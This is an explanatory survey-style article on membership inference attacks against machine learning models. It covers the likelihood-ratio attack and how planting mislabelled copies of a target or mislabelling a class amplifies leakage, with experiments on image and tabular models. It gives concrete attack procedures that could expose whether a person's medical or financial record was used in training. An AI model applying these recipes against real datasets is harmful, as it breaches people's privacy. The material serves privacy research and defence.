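# Poisoning and adversarial perturbations in membership inference attacks

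## Membership inference and the ways an attacker can interfere

A membership inference attack is an attempt to find out whether a particular record was in a machine learning model's training data. The attacker already has all or most of the record, such as a patient's blood tests or a photograph of a face. A record that was in the training data is a member, any other record is a non-member, and the record the attacker is testing is the target.

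That yes-or-no answer can be sensitive. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) brought the attack to machine learning in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. They gave the example of a model trained on the clinical records of people with one disease, perhaps to work out drug doses. Anyone who can show that a patient's record was in the training data has shown that the patient has the disease. The sensitivity depends on the dataset. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) point out that membership may be harmless to reveal when a model learned from the general population, but that membership in the training data of a model that predicts response to cancer immunotherapy amounts to a cancer diagnosis. Before the idea was applied to machine learning, Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing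 Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, detected individual people in pooled DNA to which each had contributed less than 0.1%. Membership tests also have benign uses. In *Canary in a Coalmine*, Wen, Bansal and colleagues (2022) imagine a client who has asked a company to remove a private image from its model and wants to check that it complied.

Most membership inference attacks are passive. The attacker only queries a finished model with the target or ordinary variants of it, such as a mirrored image. In an active attack, the attacker changes the training data, the starting model or the training process, or uses optimisation to alter the inputs sent to the model. Earlier work studied attackers who took part in training, but research on attackers who only add records to someone else's training set, then use the resulting model to learn about other people's records, dates from 2022.

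### The standard game

Researchers state the problem as a game between a challenger, who trains the model, and an attacker. In the version that Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022), in *Truth Serum*, use for a single target, it runs as follows:

1. The challenger draws a training set D from some population of records and chooses at random whether the target joins it.
2. The challenger trains a model on D with the target, or on D alone.
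3. The challenger gives the attacker query access to the model.
4. The attacker guesses whether the target was in the training data, and wins if the guess is right.

The attacker knows the target, the training algorithm and the population D came from, but not D itself. Query access usually means that the attacker can submit any input and receive the model's predicted probability for each class. Label-only access is harder for the attacker because the model returns only its predicted class.

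Blind guessing wins the game half the time. Two rates, measured over many rounds, describe how much better an attack does. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attacker correctly calls members. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that the attacker wrongly calls members. An attacker can always raise the TPR by accepting a higher FPR, so a TPR means little without its FPR.

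The simplest attack exploits the fact that training pushes a model to do well on its training records. The attacker calls the target a member if the model's loss on it (a measure of error, low when the model gives high confidence to the right answer) falls below some cut-off. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, ran this attack on an image classifier that they had trained on half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. It guessed correctly 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, where it should have been surest that it had found members. Some pictures are so easy that any competent model classifies them with great confidence whether or not it trained on them, so a low loss on these pictures is no evidence of membership.

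### Shadow models and the likelihood-ratio attack

To get past this difficulty, the attacker has to learn how models behave on this particular target. Shokri and colleagues introduced shadow models, which the attacker trains to imitate the model under attack, using data the attacker has chosen and therefore knows. Shokri and colleagues then trained a classifier on the shadow models' outputs to label records "in" or "out".

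Carlini and colleagues put shadow models to a more exact use in their likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA. The attacker trains many shadow models on random samples from the population, half of them with the target (the IN models) and half without it (the OUT models). Carlini and colleagues trained 256 in most of their experiments, at about six minutes each for the CIFAR models, so roughly a day of computing. The attacker then records the confidence p that each shadow model gives to the target's correct class. These confidences crowd up against 0 and 1, which makes their distribution awkward to describe, so the attacker rescales each one with the logit function:

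φ(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

A confidence of 0.9 becomes 2.2, 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9. Confidences that looked almost identical are now well apart, and the rescaled scores follow something close to a bell curve. The attacker fits one Gaussian to the scores of the IN models, with mean m₁ and standard deviation s₁, and another to the scores of the OUT models, with mean m₀ and standard deviation s₀. Last, the attacker queries the model under attack, rescales its confidence into a score c, and computes

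Λ = N(c; m₁, s₁²) / N(c; m₀, s₀²)

where N(c; m, s²) is the height at c of the Gaussian with that mean and variance. A large Λ means that the score looks much more like the work of an IN model than of an OUT model. The choice of a ratio has a theoretical warrant. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, establishes that when two hypotheses are fully specified no other test catches more true cases at the same rate of false alarms. LiRA only approximates this ideal, since it looks at a single number from the model and assumes Gaussian curves.

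Suppose that, on some target, OUT models have an average score of 2 (a confidence of 0.88), IN models have an average score of 5 (0.993), and both standard deviations are 1. The model under attack returns a confidence of 0.99, which corresponds to a score of 4.6. The likelihood ratio is then about 27 in favour of membership.

An attacker who wants to prepare before knowing the target can train only OUT models, then measure how unusual the observed score would be for a model not trained on the target. This "offline" variant takes less compute, and Carlini and colleagues found that at a 0.1% FPR its TPR was at most 20% lower than the full attack's with the same number of shadow models.

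LiRA remains the standard for comparison. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) describes it as the closest practical approximation to a record's true vulnerability. Later work has mostly reduced the compute that passive attacks need or extracted more information from the same outputs. RMIA (2024) compares the target record with many others from the population and can work with one or two shadow models. In *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* (2025), Du, Li and colleagues first identify the records they can most confidently call members, then train new shadow models that take those findings into account. This raised LiRA's TPR more than fivefold at an FPR of 0.001% on one dataset of handwritten digits. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) reports a further gain of over 25% in TPR at low FPRs compared with strong earlier attacks.

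### Why separation decides the outcome

The distance between the IN and OUT score distributions limits how well any attack based on the score can do. If both distributions are Gaussian with equal variance, and scores are measured in standard deviations from the OUT mean, then OUT scores have mean 0 and variance 1, and IN scores have mean g and variance 1, where g is the gap between the means. The likelihood ratio then increases with the score, so the best test is a cut-off on the score. For an FPR of 0.1%, the cut-off is 3.09, which only one OUT score in a thousand exceeds. The TPR is the share of IN scores above this cut-off, 1 − Φ(3.09 − g), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian.

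A second measure, the area under the curve (AUC), summarizes the attack's performance over all possible cut-offs. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen IN model scores higher on the target than a randomly chosen OUT model, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Gaussian scores, the AUC is Φ((m₁ − m₀) / √(s₁² + s₀²)). Knolle and colleagues use this formula to give every patient record in a dataset a vulnerability score.

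| Gap between the means, in standard deviations | TPR at 0.1% FPR | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.8% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.92 |
| 3 | 46% | 0.98 |
| 4 | 82% | 0.998 |

Increasing the gap from one to three multiplies the TPR by about 25, while the AUC rises only from fair to excellent. The table also shows why a likelihood ratio of 27 in the earlier example was not enough for an attacker who tolerates one false accusation in a thousand. That target had a gap of three, and its score of 4.6 lay only 2.6 standard deviations above the OUT mean.

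The gap matters only relative to the spread, so halving both standard deviations helps an attacker as much as doubling the distance between the means. For the same reason, underestimating the spread makes an attack look stronger than it is. Experimenters usually train each shadow model on half of one fixed pool of data, and the overlap makes the models more alike than independent ones would be. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, calculate that this can cut the measured variance to about half its true value. In that case, a true gap of 1 standard deviation would be measured as 1.4, and a TPR of 1.8% as nearly 5%. Many published figures come from such set-ups and are probably somewhat too high.

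An attacker who adds copies of the target to the training data makes its membership harder to infer. Tramèr and colleagues explain that the copies make the model very confident on the target whether or not the original is present, so the confidence distributions for the two cases move up together and the gap between them closes. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) reports the same effect from the defender's side. On 24 vulnerable records, RMIA's AUC fell from 0.68 to 0.50 with exact copies in the data and to 0.48 with near-duplicates. LiRA, which started at 0.80, also failed. An attacker therefore needs to increase the target's influence, meaning how much its presence changes the model, rather than how well the model remembers it.

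### What the success rates mean

Papers in this field mostly report the TPR at a fixed, low FPR, typically 0.1% or 1%. Carlini and colleagues justified this metric with two hypothetical attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random on everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time on every user. Both have the same average accuracy, but the first seriously breaches the privacy of the users it identifies, while the second is useless. The contrast is nearly as sharp on real models. On CIFAR-10, LiRA had an average accuracy of 63.8% and the loss attack 59.4%, but at a 0.1% FPR, LiRA's TPR was 8.4% and the loss attack's was zero.

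An attacker who has just received a positive answer wants to know something else again, namely how likely it is to be correct. This is precision, the share of records called members that really are members, and it depends on how many non-members were among the candidates. Take an attack with a 20% TPR at a 1% FPR. Given 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, it flags 200 members and 10 non-members, a precision of 95%. Given 1,000 members and 99,000 non-members, it still flags 200 members but now 990 non-members, and precision drops to about 17%. The attack is the same and the model is the same. If π is the share of members among the candidates, the general formula is

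precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

The second case is more realistic, since a hospital's dataset usually includes only a small fraction of the people who could have been in it. Cutting the FPR to 0.1% at the same TPR would raise precision in that case back to 67%, which is why researchers focus so much on low FPRs.

Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, show how far this can weaken a passive attack. They trained CIFAR-10 models with standard precautions against overfitting (fitting training records much better than new ones) and had the attacker set the cut-off using only shadow models. The attacker aimed for an FPR of 0.001% and got 0.033% on average. Precision varied widely between models, averaging 91% when one candidate in ten was a member and 67% when one in a hundred was.

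Average attack success hides large differences between patients. Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models on each of seven medical datasets and measured attack success for each patient. The attack did hardly better than chance for most patients but was nearly perfect for a few. Outliers tend to be exposed because their presence changes the model more, while typical records are protected by their similarity to many others. Poisoning threatens this protection. Tramèr and colleagues found that it helps the attacker most against the records that were safest to begin with.

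### The game with a poisoning step

Tramèr and colleagues add one step to the standard game. After the challenger has drawn D and decided whether to include the target, but before training, the attacker sends the challenger a set of records it has crafted, called poisons. The challenger then trains on D and the poisons, with or without the target. As in the standard game, the attacker queries the trained model and guesses whether the target was included.

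The attacker chooses the poisons without knowing whether the target is in the training data, and the poisons are added either way, so their presence does not indicate membership. They can only change the target's effect on the model, so that a model trained with the target and the poisons differs more from one trained with the poisons alone. The attacker can include the same poisons when training shadow models, and so learn what the two distributions look like after poisoning. Because the attacker can also choose to add no poisons, which gives the original game, the best possible attacker does at least as well with poisoning allowed as without it.

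This attacker has limited power, since they add the poisons only once, take no further part in training, and may use very few poisons, in some attacks a single record. However, Tramèr and colleagues did not require the poisons to look innocent, so their game allows records with obviously wrong labels. An attacker who poisons the data to expose one chosen person must also pick that person before the victim trains the model. By contrast, Du and colleagues distinguish attackers who can train shadow models after learning the targets from those who must do so beforehand, but both attack a model that already exists.

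### Where an attacker can interfere

Training data is one of four places where an active attacker can act, and each asks something different of the attacker.

- Training data. The attacker must be able to get records into the dataset, for instance by contributing to a collection that the victim gathers from the public. To raise the risk for everyone's records at once, the attacker needs a much larger share, up to half of the data in the experiments of Tramèr and colleagues. That is plausible when two organisations pool their data to train a model together.
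- Starting weights. Many developers fine-tune an existing model instead of training from nothing. An attacker who publishes such a model needs no access to the victim's data or training run, but the victim must choose that model and later give the attacker some way to query, or at least inspect, the result.
- Updates during joint training. In federated learning several parties train one model without pooling their records: each trains a copy on its own data and sends the changes to a central server, which combines them. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, observe that the likely attackers here are insiders, either the server or a participant. They watch the model through many rounds and can send manipulated updates in response to what they see. *Truth Serum* grants its attacker neither power. The price is a seat inside the training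 process, and a poisoning attack from 2025, *Find a Scapegoat*, belongs to this setting.
- Queries. The attacker leaves the model alone and uses optimisation to alter the input, looking for one on which IN and OUT models respond differently. Wen and colleagues assume an attacker with shadow models and a model that returns confidence scores for arbitrary inputs. Anyone who can run LiRA already has both, which makes this the least demanding of the four.

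An attacker who supplies the pretrained weights may undo the protection that fine-tuning is commonly thought to give against membership inference. Jebreel and Sánchez found that fine-tuning a model pretrained on a large public image collection, together with precautions against overfitting, cut LiRA's TPR on CIFAR-10 from 10.3% to 0.5% at a 0.1% FPR. Their starting models had not been tampered with, so this result applies to a passive attacker, and the experiment was not designed to test one who supplies the weights.

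Some researchers have studied even more powerful attackers, who control part of the training code or choose the model's architecture. Knolle and colleagues exclude attackers who can change the architecture, see the parameters or follow the updates during training, because they consider such powers unrealistic when a model is deployed carefully. They do not list attackers who only contribute records among these exclusions.

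The main formal defence is differential privacy (DP), which guarantees that adding or removing one record can change the distribution of trained models only by a bounded amount. Two parameters, epsilon and delta, set the bound. Tramèr and colleagues note that this guarantee protects a person's record in any dataset, including a poisoned one.

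## Poisoning one target with mislabelled copies

Tramèr and colleagues consider an attacker who can add records to someone else's training set and wants to know whether a particular record is already in it. The attacker adds several copies of this target record, all with the same wrong label. If the target is a photograph of a ship, for example, the attacker might add eight copies labelled "frog". Researchers call such records dirty-label poisons because anyone who looked at one would see that its label is wrong.

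### Influence and memorisation

Planting correctly labelled copies, the more obvious plan, closes the gap between IN and OUT models. Standard training of a classifier minimises the loss −log p, where p is the model's confidence in a record's label, so each record pushes up the model's score for that label in proportion to 1 − p. If planted copies have already raised the confidence on the ship to 0.999, the original photograph adds a push of only 0.001, and its presence barely changes the model. If the confidence is 0.02, the push is 0.98, nearly a thousand times stronger.

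*Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* offers a small mathematical model of this effect. The model's confidence score for the target rises with the number of correct copies, along a curve that gradually flattens. IN models have k planted copies and the original, while OUT models have only the k copies, so the original is worth one more step along the flattening curve. For kernel ridge regression, a simple method that allows an exact calculation, the share of the gap that survives k copies is

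gap(k) / gap(0) = λ(1 + λ) / ((k + λ)(k + 1 + λ))

where λ describes how strongly the method resists fitting a single record. A λ of about 3.5 roughly matches the paper's results on CIFAR-10. With that value, one planted copy leaves 64% of the gap, four copies leave 25% and eight leave 11%. The fit is loose and neural networks are not kernel regressions, but the measurements point the same way. Correctly labelled additions raised the average score of OUT models by 5.45 and that of IN models by only 3.10. Measured in standard deviations, the gap fell from 1.34 to 0.10 with near-duplicates and to 0.04 with exact copies.

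Someone might poison training data to discredit membership tests. Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) did this with language models in *What Really is a Member?* and drove the accuracy of existing tests well below that of random guessing.

To infer membership, an attacker needs the target record to influence the model, even if the model ends up fitting it poorly. Mislabelled copies of the target increase its influence by lowering the model's confidence in the correct label to a level where one correctly labelled record still raises it substantially.

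### A perfect attack on a nearest-neighbour classifier

Tramèr and colleagues first show the principle on a k-nearest-neighbour classifier, where they can prove that it works. This classifier stores the labelled training records and gives each new input the most common label among the k records closest to it.

Suppose k = 3 and the target is a photograph whose correct label is "ship". The attacker plants three records: an exact copy labelled "ship", an exact copy labelled "frog", and a very slightly altered copy, also labelled "frog". The attacker then asks the classifier to label the target.

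| | The three nearest records | Vote | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target in the data | original (ship), exact copy (ship), exact copy (frog) | 2 to 1 | ship |
| Target not in the data | exact copy (ship), exact copy (frog), altered copy (frog) | 1 to 2 | frog |

The two exact copies have different labels, so their votes cancel out. The altered copy then decides the result, unless the original is in the training set and pushes it into fourth place, where its vote doesn't count. The attacker calls the target a member if the classifier answers "ship". This is right every time and takes a single query that returns only a label. For a larger odd k, the attacker adds (k − 1)/2 exact copies under each label, plus the altered one.

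The proof requires that no other record in the victim's data lie closer to the target than the altered copy does. If the victim held a second, nearly identical photograph of the ship with the right label, that photograph would take the missing original's place, and the attacker would wrongly conclude that the original was in the data.

In this setting, poisoning can create a leak where none existed. If a record is in the middle of a large cluster of records that all share its label, removing it does not change the classifier's answer on any input. An attacker who only queries the classifier can therefore do no better than guess whether the record was in the training set, but after poisoning the same attacker can tell with certainty.

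Tramèr and colleagues prove a weaker result for linear support vector machines. These classifiers separate two classes with a flat boundary that depends only on the few training records nearest to it. For a record on the outer edge of its class, the attacker can plant one point of the opposite class nearby. The boundary then lies close to the planted point if the target is in the training set and further away if it is not, and the attacker can measure that distance by querying the model. The proof assumes that the attacker knows the whole training set except whether it includes the target, and that a flat boundary can separate the two classes perfectly.

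### The attack on neural networks

Training a neural network involves random choices, so a network is unlikely to do a particular thing if and only if one record was in its training data. An attacker could in principle search for the poisons that best separate IN models from OUT models. But earlier work optimised poisons to change one model's answer on one input, while this attacker would have to optimise the difference between two distributions of models. Tramèr and colleagues judged this too hard and designed the poisons by hand.

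The attack relies on the fact that membership is easiest to infer for outliers. Most targets are ordinary, and the attacker cannot change them, but whether a record is an outlier also depends on the other training records, which the attacker can add to. If the attacker adds copies of an ordinary ship photograph labelled "frog", the correctly labelled original looks like a labelling mistake.

The attack on a target x with right label y goes as follows:

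1. The attacker picks a wrong label y′ at random and plants r copies of x under that label.
2. The victim trains on its own data and the poisons. The target may or may not be among the victim's data.
3. The attacker trains shadow models on data from the same population, adding the same r poisons to every one of them and the correctly labelled target to half.
4. The attacker runs LiRA as before, with a single query to the victim's model on x.

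An attacker who poisons the victim's data but leaves the poisons out of the shadow models can find fewer members than one who doesn't poison at all. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of *Near-Duplicate Families*, LiRA with its cut-off set for a 5% FPR had a TPR of 37% without poisoning. The TPR rose to 56% when eight mislabelled records per target were in both the victim's data and the shadow models, but fell to 13% when they were only in the victim's data.

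Tramèr and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. For each dataset they trained 128 image classifiers, each on a random half of the 50,000 pictures. They used weight decay and randomly flipped and cropped the images, which are standard ways to reduce overfitting. The models reached an average test accuracy of 91% on CIFAR-10 and 67% on CIFAR-100. The researchers chose 250 pictures at random as targets and added 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 mislabelled copies of each to the training data. Each model served in turn as the victim, with the other 127 as shadow models.

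| | TPR at 0.1% FPR, no poisons | TPR at 0.1% FPR, poisoned | FPR at 50% TPR, no poisons | FPR at 50% TPR, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7% | 59% | 24% | 0.05% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22% | 69% | 2.5% | 0.025% |

The 59% figure is for eight copies. A single mislabelled copy already multiplied the TPR on CIFAR-10 by 1.75.

Poisoning makes a positive answer much more reliable. Suppose that, before the attack, there is a one in a hundred chance that the target's record is in the dataset. By the precision formula in the previous section, a positive answer at a 0.1% FPR is correct 41% of the time without poisons and 86% of the time with them.

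The two CIFAR-10 columns suggest that the poisons made the targets about equally exposed. If all targets had the same gap between IN and OUT scores, and the scores were Gaussian with equal variance, one gap would explain both the TPR at a 0.1% FPR and the FPR at a 50% TPR. After poisoning, a gap of 3.3 standard deviations fits both measurements, giving a TPR of about 59% at a 0.1% FPR and of 50% at a 0.05% FPR. Before poisoning, a TPR of 7% at a 0.1% FPR implies a gap of 1.6, but an FPR of 24% at a 50% TPR implies a gap of only 0.7. Such a mismatch is usually explained by a mixture of a few very exposed targets, which the attack finds at a low FPR, and many nearly safe ones.

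The 480-fold fall in the FPR, from 24% to 0.05%, is an uncertain estimate. With 250 targets and 128 models there are 32,000 guesses, about half of them on non-members, so an FPR of 0.05% amounts to roughly eight false positives. The shadow models also trained on overlapping halves of one pool, which makes scores look less spread out than they are. Neither point casts doubt on an improvement of this size, but the factor could easily be different in another run.

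### How lower confidence helps the attacker

Plots of the models' confidence on one target, a picture labelled "ship", show the effect of the poisons. Without poisons, confidence in "ship" was between 99.99% and 100% for models that had trained on the picture and between 99.98% and 100% for models that had not, which was too close to tell the two groups apart. With 16 mislabelled copies in the training data, it was between 0.4% and 28.5% for models that had also trained on the original and between 0% and 2.4% for models that had not.

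The poisons reduced the model's confidence in the correct label for this picture almost to zero, whether or not the correctly labelled original was in the training set. Confidence fell further without the original, because nothing then counteracted the wrong labels. Any confidence above 2.4% identifies the target as a member, but a member with confidence between 0.4% and 2.4% still looks like a non-member.

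A model that returns only its predicted class hides this difference, since it will usually answer "frog" whether its confidence in "ship" is 1% or 20%. *Chameleon* (2023) reports that adding these poisons to a label-only attack cut its TPR to 0% at a 1% FPR. The difference also depends on the original record being able to strongly counteract the mislabelled copies. When Tramèr and colleagues capped the loss each record could contribute to training, planting more than one copy made the attack less effective at low FPRs.

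Independent experiments support the outlier explanation. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) used no targeted poisons, but it corrupted a share of the CIFAR-100 labels at random and found that models with more wrong labels were more vulnerable to membership inference. In *Do Backdoors Assist Membership Inference Attacks?*, Goto, Ashizawa and colleagues (2023) compared how strongly the neurons in one layer of the poisoned networks responded to the targets and to other pictures, and found that mislabelled copies turned the targets into outliers there as well.

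The same researchers then tried a stealthier poison, hoping to expose the targets without damaging the model's accuracy. In a backdoor attack, the planted pictures carry a trigger, such as a small pattern in one corner. The model learns to give the attacker's chosen label to any picture with that trigger while treating clean pictures normally. The attack failed to expose the targets. With its classic version, the AUC was 0.57 with one triggered copy of each target and 0.55 with 16, compared with 0.60 with no poisons. The model learned to respond to the trigger, but its response to the clean target was unchanged, because a poison has to tie a conflicting label to the target's own content.

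### What the attack depends on

Tramèr and colleagues varied the attack in several ways, mostly with four copies per target on CIFAR-10.

Poisoning did the most damage to the records that were safest before. Tramèr and colleagues ranked all the CIFAR-10 pictures by how often the passive attack succeeded on them, then compared the top and bottom 5%. For the most exposed pictures, the TPR at a 0.1% FPR was already 73%, and poisoning added little. For the least exposed, it rose from 0.1%, the rate expected from blind guessing, to 43%. Such a comparison can mislead if pictures are selected partly by chance, so they chose the pictures with one set of models and measured on another. Jebreel and Sánchez have since found that the set of records LiRA flags at very low FPRs changes a good deal from one run to the next, although the overall ranking of records is more stable.

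Some of the exposed pictures were outliers for mundane reasons, such as a bird that the makers of CIFAR-10 had labelled as a cat. The attack artificially gives a chosen record the isolation that a few records have by accident.

Poisoning made shadow models nearly unnecessary. They are essential without poisons because each picture has its own normal range of confidence. As Tramèr and colleagues added poisons, these ranges lined up, and with 16 copies roughly the same cut-off worked for every picture they plotted. An attack that applied one global cut-off to every target had a TPR of 0.1% at a 0.1% FPR without poisons and 43% with 16 copies.

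This matters in practice because the poisons differ from target to target, so an attacker who relies on shadow models has to train a new set for each one. For a large model, even one shadow model may cost too much, while slipping a few records into a public collection may cost nothing. The attacker would still have to find the right cut-off, which in the experiment was chosen afterwards from the results. One way might be to plant mislabelled copies of some records that the victim certainly does not hold and measure the model's confidence on those records.

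The wrong label has to be the same on every copy, but which label it is hardly matters. A random wrong class worked slightly better than the wrong class a trained model rated most likely or the one it rated least likely. Giving each of the four copies a different wrong label worked much worse, and at low FPRs it was worse than not poisoning at all. Tramèr and colleagues explain that contradictory labels make the model spread its confidence almost evenly over the classes, and that one more label barely changes this. The results on CIFAR-100 were the same.

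Changing the image did not help either. The researchers planted eight mislabelled copies with added noise, or rotated and shifted copies, and both did worse than exact copies. They also optimised each copy so that a group of 20 pretrained networks would assign its correct class the highest possible confidence, then mislabelled it, hoping that contradicting a very confident prediction would raise the target's influence. These copies did much worse. The researchers left the search for better poisons as an open problem.

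The attacker does not need the exact record. To simulate an attacker who has a different photograph of the same object, Tramèr and colleagues paired each CIFAR-10 picture with its nearest neighbour according to CLIP, a network that places similar images close together. Many pairs show one object from two angles or at two scales. The attacker used the neighbour to make the mislabelled poisons, train the shadow models and query the victim's model, although the victim's own data only ever contained the other picture. Compared with using the exact record, this reduced the TPR at a 0.1% FPR by a factor of less than 1.6, both with four poisons and with none.

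This is a strength for a privacy attack, because a hospital patient is exposed whichever of their scans the attacker holds. But if the attack also responds to pictures similar to the queried one, a positive answer is evidence that the training data contained something very like the record, and the attacker cannot be sure it was the record itself.

### How small the budget is

Tramèr and colleagues describe their attack as poisoning less than 0.1% of the training data. This is true for one target, since eight copies among about 25,000 training pictures is 0.03%. But to save compute, they attacked all 250 targets at once, so eight copies of each meant 2,000 poisons, equal to 8% of the clean training data, and 16 copies meant 4,000, equal to 16%. Test accuracy fell from 92% to 88%, which means 50% more errors.

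This probably does not undermine the small-budget claim, because the evidence suggests that the 250 attacks do not help one another. The attack's success on untargeted pictures stayed the same, and results were similar when Tramèr and colleagues repeated the experiment with 50 targets. *Near-Duplicate Families* adds a check from 2026, with 48 targets and eight mislabelled records for each. The models' overall accuracy stayed stable, and 256 other pictures leaked no more on average than before. None of these experiments attacked one target alone, so applying their results to a single target is an extrapolation, but a fairly safe one.

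Goto and colleagues concluded from their own CIFAR-10 run that the attack is less severe than it seems. They used a different network, the same number of targets and 20 models instead of 128. The attack worked, raising the AUC from 0.60 to 0.92 with one copy per target and to 0.98 with eight. However, test accuracy fell from 90.9% to 85.9% with one copy and to 84.7% with 16. They argue that the model's owner would notice such a loss, look for poisons and remove them.

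Two things weaken this argument. First, one copy of each target adds only 250 poisons, about 1% of the data, and lowered accuracy by five points, but 16 times as many poisons lowered it by only 1.3 points more. If the poisons alone had caused the damage, it should have grown much more with their number, so some other difference between the clean and poisoned training runs may account for part of it. Second, the loss comes from attacking 250 targets together, and an owner watching the accuracy could hardly notice eight extra pictures among 25,000.

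A search of the data itself is a more serious threat to the attacker, because eight identical pictures are easy to find, and if the original is also present, the same picture appears under two labels. The attacker could disguise the copies by rotating them or adding noise, but Tramèr and colleagues found that altered copies work less well. They did not test how well the attack works when the victim removes duplicates.

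Adding more copies soon brings little further gain. *Near-Duplicate Families* measures success by the advantage, 2 × (AUC − 0.5), which is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect attack. On targets that were already fairly exposed, with an advantage of 0.55, eight mislabelled copies added 0.24. The gain levelled off near 0.30, even with 256 copies of each target. The mathematical model had predicted that the advantage would eventually fall, because enough wrong labels should outweigh the original. The distance between the average IN and OUT scores did seem to shrink after about 32 copies, but the scores also became less spread out, and the two changes roughly offset each other.

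The increase of 0.24 looks small beside the figures from 2022. This is probably partly because the paper selected pictures that were vulnerable before poisoning, which gain least. The measure also differs, and an AUC has much less room to grow than a TPR at a low FPR.

The attack can also fail when the victim's data contains near-duplicates of the target. When the researchers added correctly labelled near-duplicates alongside the eight mislabelled copies, the attacker's advantage ended 0.34 below its unpoisoned level. Near-duplicates alone had lowered it by 0.44, so the poisons recovered only a little of the loss. If a dataset holds several similar photographs of a person, their membership may therefore be much harder to detect than that of a random CIFAR-10 picture, although the attacker could still learn that the dataset contains photographs of that kind.

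The size of the improvement also depends on how much the victim's model leaks without poisoning. The models in the 2022 experiments had ordinary protection against overfitting. Jebreel and Sánchez found that stronger precautions or a pretrained starting model can remove most of the passive attack's success. Neither their results nor those of Tramèr and colleagues show how far mislabelled copies would restore the leak in models trained this way, and testing this is probably the most useful experiment left to do on this attack.

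### The attack on tabular data

The most recent test outside image classification concerns models that never train on the private data. A developer trains a tabular foundation model once, on many prediction problems. A user then gives the model a small table of labelled rows and a new row, and it predicts the new row's label without further training. This is called in-context learning, and a member is a row in the user's table. In *TabPATE*, Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026) ran the attack on one such model, TabPFN, using five small public datasets and 128 shadow tables. They planted up to 20 mislabelled copies of each target row and applied LiRA to the model's confidence.

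| Planted copies | Mean AUC | Mean TPR at 1% FPR | TPR on German Credit | TPR on Blood Transfusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 17.3% | 4.7% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 0.84 | 36.6% | 61.4% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 0.92 | 56.0% | 85.5% | 0.0% |
| 20 | 0.96 | 75.4% | 99.8% | 15.0% |

The attack works much like the nearest-neighbour vote. If the target is absent from the table, every matching row has the wrong label, whereas if it is present, one matching row has the right label. This difference was enough to infer membership almost perfectly on the German Credit data, which records whether borrowers are good or bad risks.

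The gain is smaller than the paper's main comparison suggests. Wahdany and colleagues compare the 75.4% with a passive TPR of 9.9%, but the passive results on the five poisoned datasets average 17.3%, so the increase is a bit more than fourfold rather than almost eightfold. The budget is also far larger relative to the dataset. German Credit has 1,000 rows, so 20 copies make up at least 2% of the table, while eight copies make up 0.03% in CIFAR-10.

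On the Blood Transfusion data, planting five copies raised the AUC from 0.60 to 0.64 and planting ten raised it to 0.71, but both lowered the TPR at a 1% FPR to almost zero. An attacker who can tolerate few false positives would have done better to plant none. Wahdany and colleagues do not explain the drop, but they observe that tables with more columns leak more and that leakage also depends on how unusual a row is among its neighbours. In a table with few columns, other people's rows may closely match the target and carry the correct label. If so, they would weaken the poisons, as correctly labelled near-duplicates did on CIFAR-10.

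## Poisoning a whole class or another party's data

An attacker who plants mislabelled copies of one record must choose that record before the victim trains the model. Other attackers have no particular person in mind and may want to know which of several thousand people with one diagnosis are in a dataset, or whose records a partner organisation holds. They have to poison the data so that the model leaks the membership of many records at once, including records they will only obtain later. This takes far more poisons and leaks less about each record than an attack on a single record does.

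### Mislabelling one class

*Amplifying Membership Exposure via Data Poisoning* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on one class of a classifier's training data, such as the airplanes in CIFAR-10. The attacker cannot see the victim's data but has other pictures from the same population. The attacker gives some of these airplane pictures random wrong labels and adds them to the victim's data. The added pictures don't need to include any that the attacker will later test for membership.

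The poisons force the model to overfit that class. The general features of airplanes are not enough to fit the poisoned data, because pictures that look like airplanes now appear under all ten labels. To reduce its training loss, the model has to learn details that distinguish one airplane picture from another. It then classifies the airplanes it trained on more confidently than new ones.

Chen and colleagues measure how far a training record has become an outlier by comparing two distances. One, d_in, is the distance to the nearest record with the same label, and the other, d_out, is the distance to the nearest record with a different label:

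h = (d_out − d_in) / min(d_out, d_in)

Suppose an airplane image is at distance 4 from the nearest other airplane and distance 6 from the nearest image of another class, so h is 0.5. If the attacker plants a mislabelled airplane at distance 3, h falls to −0.33, and the original image now looks like an outlier. Models whose training records had lower values of h tended to leak more.

In the experiments, the victim starts with a feature extractor, a network that someone else has already trained to turn a picture into a list of numbers describing its content. The victim leaves this network unchanged and trains only a small classifier on top of it. Chen and colleagues tried five public feature extractors on five datasets, with 10,000 training pictures in most cases and as many non-members for comparison. Their attacker trains no shadow models. Instead, the attacker computes one score from the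 model's confidences,

M = −(1 − p_y) log p_y − Σ p_i log(1 − p_i)

where p_y is the confidence in the correct label and the sum runs over the wrong labels i. M is close to zero when the model is sure of the right answer, so the attacker calls a picture a member if M falls below a cut-off.

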